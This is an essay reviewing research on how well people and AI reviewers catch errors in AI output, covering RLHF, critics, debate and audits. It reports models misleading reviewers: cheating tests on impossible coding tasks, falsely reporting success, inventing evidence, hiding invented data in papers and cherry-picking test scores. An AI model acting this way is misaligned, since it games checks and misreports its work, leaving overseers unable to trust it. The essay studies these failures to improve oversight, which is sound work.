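Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States and found that most knew about AI mistakes and many reported checking for them, for example by comparing an answer with other online sources. Surveys like this don't measure how much of an answer people check, or whether they check the part that is wrong. The K&L Gates associate could truthfully have reported checking, since he had verified every case he found himself.

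*Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured how much the amount of checking matters, but its reviewer was an AI model, not a person. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed drafts that gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies. It could look up lines in their financial statements, one at a time.

| Lookups allowed | Share of 25 faulty drafts caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
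| 9 | 100% |

The model caught none of the errors when it read only the drafts, and all of them when it could check every line. A person would probably be less consistent, but would also have to choose how many lines to check.

Checking everything isn't always worth the time. The reviewer's instructions counted a lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours. A full check of nine lookups takes 27 minutes, so if it always finds the error, it saves time only when more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts are faulty. By those figures, a manager who believes that the pipeline gets 99 reports in 100 right has a reasonable case for skipping the check. That belief may be wrong, but a manager who never checks won't find out.

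### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied people who did check but had little time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, usually with a second model that predicts their ratings. The researchers suspected that this training would make wrong answers more convincing.

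Thirty-five experienced readers judged answers to questions about stories several thousand words long. They had three minutes to decide and could see the story, two possible answers, and the model's choice with its argument. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The table gives the share of wrong answers they accepted.

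| Task and training signal | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of answers to this kind of question | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general ratings of chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests in place of ratings | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The rates rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first row and 18.3 in the last. Wen and colleagues call them false positive rates, meaning the share of wrong answers that reviewers accepted, not the share of false alarms. Subtracting a rate from 100% gives the detection rate, which fell from 59% to 35% in the first row. In that set-up, reviewers misjudged 58.5% of all answers after training, more than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

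The reviewers put in at least as much effort after the models were trained, but the answers had changed. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after the training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests. The trained reading models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the few tests that reviewers thought of, while the untrained model's code typically failed the first test.

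Three minutes isn't enough to read one of these stories, so time pressure must account for some of the misses. The experiment can't show how many, because the time limits never varied.

In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged the training half of the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They went through the code and found that, during training, the software had cut the stories off very early. In 86 to 88% of examples, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model that scored the answers never received the story, so it could reward answers for sounding right but couldn't check whether they were correct. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

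Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the reading set-ups with full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they put the cuts back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising scores and falling accuracy did not return, so the cuts don't explain everything. In a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen's team stood by its conclusion, arguing that such cuts are common in practice and that withholding the story imitated raters who have no time to check long texts.

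The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, although Chandna and colleagues still think the risk is plausible. It casts much less doubt on the measurements of how often people miss errors. The reviewers had the stories, and Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun that part. Even before the disputed training, reviewers accepted more than 40% of wrong answers about stories and 30% of faulty programs.

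### Why people and a model can beat both

An earlier experiment on *scalable oversight* was more encouraging. Research in this area looks for methods that would let people judge AI work they could not reliably judge unaided. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tested one of the simplest methods, letting people question the model in a chat. One task used multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. The other used questions about stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read, with a limit of five minutes per story.

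| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

In an experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people working with the model scored about 10 points higher than the model alone, which suggests that they caught some of its mistakes. Each task had only four participants. The researchers had excluded a fifth person from each task for beating the model unaided, because the experiment was about people who can't. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which a real reviewer doesn't. With the model's help, they became overconfident. Their average confidence on exam questions rose by 26 points, while their accuracy rose by 18.

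Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and doubt that participants caught many of the model's errors. On exam questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered wrongly. The gap was wider in a second dataset from the same team, at 3.6 against 5.8. If questioning the model exposed its errors, one might expect longer conversations to lead to correct answers more often. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

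A rough calculation shows that this could be enough. Suppose a participant either knows the answer or guesses among four options. A score of 57.2% then means knowing 42.9% of the answers, since 0.429 + 0.571 × ¼ ≈ 0.572. The model, asked plainly, also scored 57.2%. If it does equally well on the questions that the participant doesn't know, and the participant copies its answer to all of those, the expected score is

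0.429 + 0.571 × 0.572 ≈ 0.756

which is almost exactly the measured 75.4%. The match is partly luck. The model probably does worse on questions that people find hard, and people misjudge what they know. But the calculation shows that a team can beat both of its members without anyone noticing a single error by the model.

The reanalysis has its own weakness, because conversations may simply run longer when the questions are hard. The pattern was also absent from the story questions, where participants could check the model's answers against the text. Several asked the model for a quotation and then looked for it in the story.

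The exam-question results matter for the future because, as models learn more, people gain less by answering the questions they know. A manager with 20 years in Norvane's industry can correct a report where the manager knows something the agents don't. If the agents know everything the manager does, a manager who corrects only from their own knowledge will approve whatever the agents produce.

### Questions the reviewers couldn't answer themselves

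Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, using questions whose answers most participants wouldn't know. The topics were contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers. The researchers told participants that the model was usually but not always right, and chose the questions so that it was right on exactly 75% of them.

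In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. They guessed an answer and gave a probability, talked to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then answered again. They couldn't use outside sources. The instructions included tips from Bowman's participants, such as restarting the conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself. Half also read the model's arguments for both answers first.

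Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it. The model alone scored 75%, so participants would have done better to copy its answer every time. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which also found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

The published counts are enough to estimate a detection rate. Each participant had one question on which the model's answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 (38%) still got that question right. To reach 71% accuracy overall, participants must have failed to accept about 18% of the model's correct answers. Subtracting this from 38% gives a detection advantage of roughly 20 points. This overstates their detection, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation, leaving no error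 to catch. In 40 others, participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told them.

Reading arguments for both sides didn't improve accuracy overall. It did help on questions the model got wrong, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. Half of the participants also knew they could earn a £6 bonus if another AI could successfully imitate their questioning strategies, but this made no measurable difference.

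### Twenty minutes of research per question

The first study gave people little time and nothing to check against, so the second gave participants more time and access to sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers who had done well on a trial task and paid them $17.50 for each of 48 questions, which took about 16 hours of research per person. For each question, participants gave a probability, read an answer with reasons written by GPT-4, and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and gave a third. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

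| | Number of people | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer, then research | 106 in both groups | 74% | 4 points |
| The same, with suggested research questions | | 73% | 6 points |
| Research only, no AI answer | 10 | 73% | 12 points |

Participants' research didn't raise their accuracy above the 75% they would again have scored by copying GPT-4. The suggested research questions didn't help, and among the first 67 people to finish they did slight harm, perhaps because experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to help a layperson.

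The change in participants' confidence is more worrying for anyone who relies on a final check. On average, research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when the answer was wrong. Confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was somewhat informative, but confidence in wrong answers should have fallen. The last 39 participants could earn a $15 bonus per correct answer on most questions, but this didn't prevent the rise.

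Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. They think participants grew more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims. A long answer with a wrong conclusion can contain many true statements, and each one a reader verifies makes the whole answer look sounder. The same would happen with the Norvane report. A manager who checks the balance sheet for $320 million would find it on the line for long-term loans, and the earnings of $100 million would match too. After these two checks, the ratio of 3.2 would look well supported, and the manager would see less reason to read the line with the other $40 million.

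*Automation bias*, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and neglect evidence against it, is harder to separate from justified trust in these experiments. People who know that a model is usually right should lean towards its answer. In the first study, a conversation multiplied participants' odds on the model's answer by about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. Someone who started at 50% would end at about 82% if the answer was right and 69% if it was wrong. That small gap reflects how much participants learned about whether the particular answer was right.

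The ten people who never saw an AI answer scored 73% overall, the same as everyone else, so some of the mistakes must come from the difficulty of the subject and not from having read GPT-4's opinion first. Their scores were also far more spread out. Two of them reached 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to be sure, and the researchers didn't assign them at random. But the pattern is what one would expect if seeing the AI's answer moves both strong and weak participants' scores closer to the AI's own. If so, showing an unusually good analyst the agents' report before they have formed a view might make their review less accurate.

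According to the published version of the paper (2026), these null results cover only simple methods and are weak evidence about scalable oversight in general. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also old, and current models would probably get more of these questions right. Reviewers would then have fewer errors to find, but they might also become more complacent, as Passi and Singh warn.

### Experts and the size of the error

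Most people in these experiments judged work outside their own field, but *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts on work closer to their profession. Three AI agents rated videos of teaching, and the researchers planted errors in some of the ratings. Human experts who had rated the teaching themselves then recorded how much they agreed with each AI rating.

The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings, a detection advantage of 34 points. That is better than the roughly 20 points in Recchia's first study, though the tasks are too different to compare closely. The experts rarely changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's, so the errors they missed seldom affected their own judgments.

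They were more likely to notice an error when the rating was further off. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, so they missed almost half of even the largest errors.

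## Critiques, debate and step-by-step checking as aids to the reviewer

The experts in *EduPanel* had no help finding the planted errors. Researchers have tried to help reviewers by giving them a model's list of suspected errors, having two debaters argue in front of them, and splitting the work into steps small enough to check.

An aid can bring a reviewer closer to the ceiling on the detection advantage by pointing to evidence already on the page, or raise the ceiling by supplying evidence the page lacks. Which of these it can do depends mostly on what it has access to. A model that has only the six pages on Norvane can flag that page 5 contradicts page 2, but it can't find $40 million that the extraction agent never wrote down.

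| Aid | What the manager gets | What it adds to the six pages |
|---|---|---|
| Critique by a model that has only the report | A list of suspected errors | Nothing from this run, though the model may know the industry |
| Critique by a model that also has the sources | The same, with reasons from the sources | Whatever the model noticed in the sources |
| Debate with quotations | Two opposing arguments | The quoted passages |
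| Step-by-step checking | The input and output of each step | The intermediate outputs |

### Training a critic

A *critic model* takes a task and an answer, and writes comments on what is wrong with the answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained one to imitate critiques written by people. The answers were short summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In one example, a summary placed a story about a King Steve in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the story is set in a video game.

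The researchers then asked paid reviewers to find flaws in summaries. The reviewers had the source text, and some also had eight critiques from the model, which they could copy, edit or ignore. People had deliberately written a hard-to-detect flaw into some of the summaries. Reviewers found that flaw 27% of the time without the critiques and 45% with them.

Aided reviewers wrote more criticisms, both valid and invalid. Valid ones rose from about 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and invalid ones from about 0.23 to 0.39. The people who had planted the flaws judged 73% of the unaided reviewers' criticisms valid, and 71% of the aided reviewers'. The study has no false alarm rate for summaries known to be sound, so the detection advantage is unknown.

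In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), most of the model's critiques pointed out something the summary had left out, which the model could find because it had the source text. The reviewers had the text too, so the model mainly saved them reading. The paper notes that people need only about ten minutes to evaluate such a summary, which makes the task an easy test.

When a model's critique identifies no flaw, that is weak evidence that the answer is sound. Saunders and colleagues also asked their models to answer yes or no whether a summary had a flaw, and these verdicts were better than the written critiques. The models could often detect that something was wrong without writing a comment that identified it, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models.

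### A critic for code

Imitation limits a critic to the kind of comments that people write. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) instead used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted a subtle bug and described it. They were supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then provided the human feedback by ranking several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could reward critiques for finding it and not just for sounding convincing.

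For comparison, other contractors reviewed code without a critic. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each piece, and could run the code and look things up. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to people writing shorter reviews, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries. When a reviewer doesn't know a library, the critic provides that missing knowledge as well as a careful reading.

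Both models also invented more bugs than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more invented ones. CriticGPT was most useful to human reviewers when they started from its comments and deleted the bad ones. Critiques written this way were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own, with fewer invented problems.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that one person had already rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second rater who read the critique substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. Without critiques, second raters did so for 6% of answers first rated flawless. The comparison favors the critic because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, but it still found serious problems that a first reviewer had missed. The main tests used only short code and no multi-file projects, so the results are weak evidence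 about the output of a long agent run.

### AI reviewers of research papers

Research papers are more like the Norvane report than code snippets are. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) used one language model to insert errors into papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics, and another to filter out edits that looked like typos or weren't errors. The reviewers were AI systems that had the paper but not its data or code.

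The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in OpenAIReview, caught 71.6% of the errors in a set of 24 papers. OpenAIReview, an open-source tool from a University of Chicago laboratory, goes through a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary of definitions and claims, so the model can compare a passage with something many pages earlier. With a single prompt and no tool, GPT-5.5 caught 59.8%.

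| Inserted error | GPT-5.5, single prompt | GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed experiment or analysis | 67.0% | 85.2% |
| False claim | 67.0% | 83.3% |
| Faulty reasoning | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Altered number or symbol in a formula | 45.8% | 47.3% |

The tool hardly helped with altered numbers and symbols, the closest match to Norvane's 320. Even these were easier to catch than Norvane's error, because the filter removed changes to values that the rest of the paper never used. If every later figure in a report follows from the wrong one, the report is consistent, and a critic given only the report finds no contradiction.

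Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure false alarms, because a comment on an unaltered passage could be mistaken or point to a real flaw in the original paper. Indirect evidence suggests there are many. With GPT-5.5, the tool made an average of 16 comments on papers with strong reviews, awards or many citations, and 22 on papers that had done badly. More comments are therefore some indication of a weaker paper, but good papers get many too. In a public version running on Claude Opus 4.6, users voted on only 2.5% of comments, with 407 votes in favour and 283 against. A language model classed 39% of the comments with negative votes as false positives and 17% as trivial.

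AI and human reviewers mostly comment on different things. Researchers compared the published human reviews of 70 conference papers with the combined output of three AI tools. On average, both groups commented on 7 paragraphs per paper, only the humans on another 9, and only the AI tools on another 15. The overlap was 0.23 on the measure that legal researchers use to compare two document reviewers. Humans wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as its novelty. The AI tools concentrated on technical details, claims and experiments.

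This makes AI tools look like a useful complement to a person, but these papers had no inserted errors, so it's unclear whether the tools caught different errors or only commented on different paragraphs. Some of the 15 extra paragraphs may have been sound.

Results also depend heavily on the model and the instructions. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, on 145 inserted errors. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check the numbers and figures. Half of the reviews written without access to a paper's figures described those figures anyway. These rates don't apply to leading models, but a manager who buys a review tool can't assume it checks anything unless somebody has tested it on known errors.

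### Debate about a passage the judge can't see

A critic can be wrong, so the manager also has to review the critique. In a *debate*, two debaters defend opposing answers, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The main experiments use questions about science-fiction stories several thousand words long. The debaters can read the whole story, but the judge sees only short quotations that the debaters choose and the software confirms as exact.

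Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used human debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team, and human judges. As a baseline, some judges questioned a single adviser, whom the researchers assigned to defend the wrong answer about half the time. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used AI debaters, with both people and language models as judges.

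| Debaters or adviser | Judge | Question only | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael) | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael) | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan) | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

When the adviser is wrong half the time, the detection advantage in percentage points is twice the accuracy minus 100. The human judges in Khan's experiment were about 78% accurate with one adviser, an advantage of about 56 points. With a debate, they were about 88% accurate, an advantage of about 76 points if we treat one debater's answer as the report under review. People who can read the whole story answer about 90% of such questions correctly, so debate closed most of the gap between them and judges with one adviser.

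Quotation explains much of this. Human debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, but they chose the parts that mattered. An adviser defending a wrong answer has no reason to quote the sentence that refutes it, whereas an opponent in a debate can quote it. In 52% of the wrong judgments with a human adviser, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence.

Khan and colleagues tested this by changing what the debaters could submit, with GPT-4 Turbo as both debater and judge. Accuracy fell when debaters could only argue. It was highest when they could only quote, because any free text helped the debater defending the wrong answer. Nobody has shown the same for human judges, but the result suggests that debate works mainly by giving judges evidence they lacked. The debaters' skill matters because it determines which evidence they choose. In Michael's experiment, GPT-4 quoted about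 a third as much new text per round as human debaters did and often repeated itself, which may be why its debates brought no gain. Khan and colleagues also generated 16 versions of each argument and had a model pick the most persuasive. This made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser.

Judges still made mistakes when good evidence was available. In 38% of the wrong judgments in Michael's human debates, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side. In 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either debater could reply. In 46%, the honest debater failed to use important evidence.

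Later studies of arguments without verified quotations are less encouraging. As the last section described, reading a model's arguments for both answers brought no overall gain in Recchia's first study. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that, in conversations with a single model, people with little confidence in their answer were persuaded of false claims as easily as of true ones. People who were already confident of the truth were harder to mislead, but participants gave only 21% of their first answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong. Neither study tested debate with quotations from a hidden text, so they don't contradict the earlier results.

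The lending firm could have one agent argue for the loan and another against it, both with access to the 12 documents. The opposing agent could quote the balance-sheet line for the $40 million due this year, which the manager would otherwise never see. But neither agent could quote the corrected annual report, because it isn't in the folder. The software also confirms only that the quoted words appear in the source, so it can pass a quotation that is accurate but irrelevant, like the 256 shares in the Take-Two question. The experiments were also easier because somebody had already narrowed each question to two answers, one of them right. A finished report usually has no rival version, so someone has to decide which of its claims are worth a debate.

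### Checking each summary against the level below

A manager could instead split the review into parts small enough to check properly. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried this with whole novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. A program cut each book into sections, and a version of GPT-3 summarised every section. The model then summarised those summaries, about a dozen at a time, until one summary covered the book. Human reviewers, whose judgments also trained the model, compared each summary only with the text it summarised, which could itself be a set of summaries. They never had to read the whole book, which the researchers estimate would have made each judgment over 50 times more expensive.

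Each check gives the reviewer an intermediate output that the final summary lacks, so it can expose errors made at that step but not errors that were already in the step's input.

| What the check misses | In a novel | At the lending firm |
|---|---|---|
| An error from a lower level | A chapter summary accurately repeats a false event from a section summary | The ratio is correct for the debt table, but the table is wrong |
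| Context from elsewhere | Someone in *Pride and Prejudice* asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the summary reports a marriage proposal | A filing leaves leases out of "debt", but the definition is in another document |
| A pattern of small details | Resentment builds through moments too minor for any chapter summary | Each of several documents mentions one slightly late payment |
| A detail that matters only later | A clue in a mystery | A change of auditor in March, before a correction in July |

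When the model made the *Pride and Prejudice* mistake in the study, it had only the passage, in which "hand" could have meant marriage. A reviewer with the same passage would have had no reason to object.

Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rate summaries of the whole book. These summaries scored significantly lower than any of the individual steps. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received 6 out of 7, but its average was well below the human average. The researchers attribute the drop to errors that accumulate from level to level. A firm that checks only single steps would therefore overestimate the quality of its final reports, even if every check were competent.

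Current models can read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need this method for that, but agent pipelines still divide work in the same way. A reviewer who checks the writing agent's work with only the analyst's notes is in the same position as Wu's reviewers.

### Right answers with wrong steps

Checking the steps can still reveal faults that checking the answer can't. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained models on school mathematics in two ways. *Outcome-based* training rewards a model when its final answer is right. *Process-based* training gives feedback on the steps, either by having the model imitate worked solutions or by having people mark the first error in its own solutions. People then checked the reasoning behind 200 correct answers from each of several models.

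| Training | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for final answers, with a scoring model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of worked solutions, with a scoring model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

In the last two rows, the scoring model picked the best of 96 attempts at each problem. In both comparisons, the models gave nearly the same share of wrong answers, but the model trained on final answers used faulty reasoning to reach correct answers far more often. A reviewer who checked only answers would have rated the two about equal.

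The first gap is less certain than it looks, because both rates depend on how many reviewers had to find a mistake. If both had to, the 19.8% falls to 7.9% and the 11.4% to 4.8%. If one was enough, they rise to 31.7% and 18.0%. Some mistakes were also harmless. In one solution, the model writes that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day", then correctly works out that he uses 12 in two days.

Marks for each step may not always be necessary either. The scoring model in the table was trained only on whether final answers were right, yet its verdicts matched people's step-by-step marks more often (85%) than the answer labels it was trained on (77%). A scoring model trained on the step-by-step marks did only slightly better, and 3.5% of correct answers still had a wrong step behind them. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model found it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the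 answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

More recent studies, such as *PRO-Step*, have found the same problem. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own evaluations of 2026 models, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29%. Most real tasks are possible, so these rates don't describe everyday use, but they are a reason to check the steps when a result seems surprisingly good.

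Step-level checking also needs a reviewer who can tell a good step from a bad one. The people who marked steps for Uesato and colleagues had a correct solution to refer to, but a manager who checks the analysis agent's choice among five definitions of earnings does not.

### When every part passes and the whole is wrong

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this difficulty could make step-by-step checking fail where it matters most. They consider a plan to have AI agents do much of the research on whether future AI systems are safe, and they assume that these agents are themselves honest. The agents' findings would feed into an overall estimate of the probability that the next model is secretly pursuing its own goals.

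Some parts of that work require judgement however finely they are divided. For example, a researcher may build a small model with a known defect and show that a test detects it. Someone must still decide how far that result applies to a much more capable model, and experts may disagree. Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes on such questions to be systematic. Developers train models on human approval, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people don't notice.

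The argument also concerns how the findings are combined. Ten studies may each support the conclusion that a model is safe, but if they all rely on the same wrong theory of how models behave, they can all be wrong, even though the researchers did each study reasonably and were honest about its uncertainty.

Suppose ten checks each have a 10% chance of passing a faulty system. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten pass it is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Now suppose that in 5% of cases the fault lies in an assumption that all ten share, so they all pass it. If each check independently misses about 5.3% of the other cases, its overall miss rate is still 10%, but the chance that all ten pass a faulty system is now about 5%. Testing the checks one at a time wouldn't reveal the difference.

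Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument and not an experiment, but some measurements support the part about correlation. In Singh and Pawar's pipeline, more than twice as many false figures got past all three gates as independent gates would have let through. The AI reviewers of research papers show a larger effect. Nguyen and colleagues ran six models in the same tool, and their individual detection rates ranged from 33.0% to 71.6%. If their misses were independent, all six together would have missed

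0.284 × 0.319 × 0.442 × 0.474 × 0.546 × 0.670 ≈ 0.007

or 0.7% of the errors. They actually missed 16.7%. Part of the excess may come from the test itself, since in a sample of 40 inserted errors the researchers judged two not to be errors and five to be ambiguous. The models also shared a tool and its instructions. Still, a manager who counts six approvals as six independent opinions would be far too confident.

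The best reply is that this is a reason to choose checks carefully, not to give up on dividing the work. Bowkis and colleagues accept that decomposition is useful whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole, even if some still require judgement. It is an open question whether this holds for safety research, but they think researchers could test it, for example by hiding errors in a set of papers or by using finished projects whose results the models haven't seen. Safety-case engineers already have methods for mapping which pieces of evidence depend on each other. An assessment that relies on a few decisive results also has fewer hidden dependencies than one that combines hundreds, though somebody has to choose those results well.

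The reply is stronger for a lending firm than for a developer of very advanced AI. The firm makes many loans, so defaults will eventually expose an assumption its checks share. Bowkis and colleagues worry about a case where the first serious mistake could be catastrophic, so nobody could rely on learning from it. The firm can also vary its checks more easily. Five more agents recalculating Norvane's ratio from the same table would all get 3.2, while one person adding up the loans in the balance sheet would get 3.6.

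## What reviewers find when they also see the trace

A reviewer can correct the ratio by adding up the loans in Norvane's balance sheet, but needs the trace to see whether the analysis agent tried five definitions of earnings and reported the most favorable one.

Suppose a company is too indebted for a loan, but each of five definitions of earnings has an independent 20% chance of putting it within the limit. An agent that commits to one definition in advance will report "within the limit" 20% of the time, while an agent that tries all five and reports the best will do so 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of the time. For a manager who sees only the verdict, the total variation distance between honest and selective runs is 0.67 − 0.20 = 0.47. They can reach that advantage only by flagging every favourable report, including the honest ones. A manager with a complete trace can count the attempts and always tell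 the two apart, so the distance is 1. Real definitions of earnings overlap, so trying five would help the agent less than this, and the verdict would give the manager even less evidence.

The trace is that useful only if it is complete and accurate, and an agent's own account of its work may be neither. The trace also can't include information the agents never found, such as Norvane's corrected annual report.

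### Two AI scientists and four research flaws

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) measures how much a trace helps when the final artifact is a research paper. It examines two open-source "AI scientist" systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which plan a machine-learning project, write the code, run the experiments and write the paper.

The researchers invented a task so that it could not have appeared in either system's training data. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a program has to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting rows. The rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The researchers then tested for four flaws.

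| Flaw | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | Choose 4 of 20 datasets that range from easy to hard | Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of its selections. The AI Scientist v2 favoured the easiest of five levels (47% of choices) when it could see earlier best scores, but not otherwise (18%) |
| Training on the test data | Wrong labels in 20 or 30% of the test data, which limit an honest score to about 80 or 70% | Neither system did this, but both sometimes used a smaller or invented dataset instead of the one supplied |
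| Reporting a flattering measure | Two equally valid measures that disagree on the test data | No sign of picking the better score, but the choice depended on which measure came first in the instructions |
| Reporting the best of several attempts | Five finished projects, with their test scores reversed | Both systems followed the test scores |

In the last experiment, the researchers reversed the order of the test scores, giving the best score to the project with the worst training results, the second best to the second worst, and so on. A careful scientist chooses between versions of a method before looking at the test scores, because the best of many test scores is partly luck, so the reversal should have made no difference. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the project with the worst training results before the reversal, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose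 from 1% to 10%.

The swapped datasets show why such flaws can be hard to detect from a paper alone. Three of The AI Scientist v2's runs reported 100% accuracy on data where a legitimate method should score about 70 or 80%. A reader who knew about the wrong labels would have seen at once that this was impossible, but the researchers had kept them secret. In another run, Agent Laboratory invented its own data and didn't mention this in its paper. It reported 66% accuracy, which would look unremarkable even to a reader who knew about the wrong labels.

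### The same papers with logs and code

Luo and colleagues then used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to audit projects by the two systems. For each flaw, the model checked 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. It read either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

| Flaw | Paper alone: detection / false alarms | Advantage | With logs and code: detection / false alarms | Advantage |
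|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 67% / 52% | 15 points | 87% / 42% | 45 points |
| Training on test data | 47% / 56% | −9 | 83% / 22% | 61 |
| Flattering measure | 42% / 44% | −2 | 76% / 29% | 47 |
| Best of several attempts | 32% / 25% | 7 | 67% / 27% | 40 |
| All four | 47% / 44% | 3 | 78% / 30% | 48 |

Overall accuracy rose from 51% to 74%.

According to Luo and colleagues, the auditor detected easy benchmarks, flattering measures and selective reporting from the logs, and the use of test data in training from the code. This is plausible, because a log lists the experiments that the paper leaves out, and a few lines of code determine which data a program trains on. But the auditor always received the logs and code together, so the scores don't show which one it needed to detect each flaw.

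The near-zero advantage from the paper alone may partly reflect how the researchers made the test. Neither system had trained on test data, so the researchers created cases of this flaw by hand, changing the code and editing the logs to match. They don't mention changing the papers. If they left the papers unchanged, the papers contained no evidence of the flaw, and no auditor could have done better than guessing. A real leak would have raised the reported score, which might look suspicious.

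The auditor's instructions also named the flaw and gave rules for recognising it, whereas a manager rarely knows beforehand what kind of fault to look for. Even so, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If 100 of 1,000 projects were faulty, an auditor with these rates would flag 78 of them and 270 of the 900 sound ones, so fewer than one in four flags would be correct.

*FARS* (2026), which describes an automated research system, reports 282 reviews in which reviewers compared the claims in AI-written papers with the code, logs and raw outputs. They found numbers with no traceable origin, references to papers that don't exist, and descriptions that didn't match the code. The paper concludes that such reviews reliably catch the most serious failures. However, we can't tell from a list of findings how much the reviewers missed.

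### Right results with the wrong explanation

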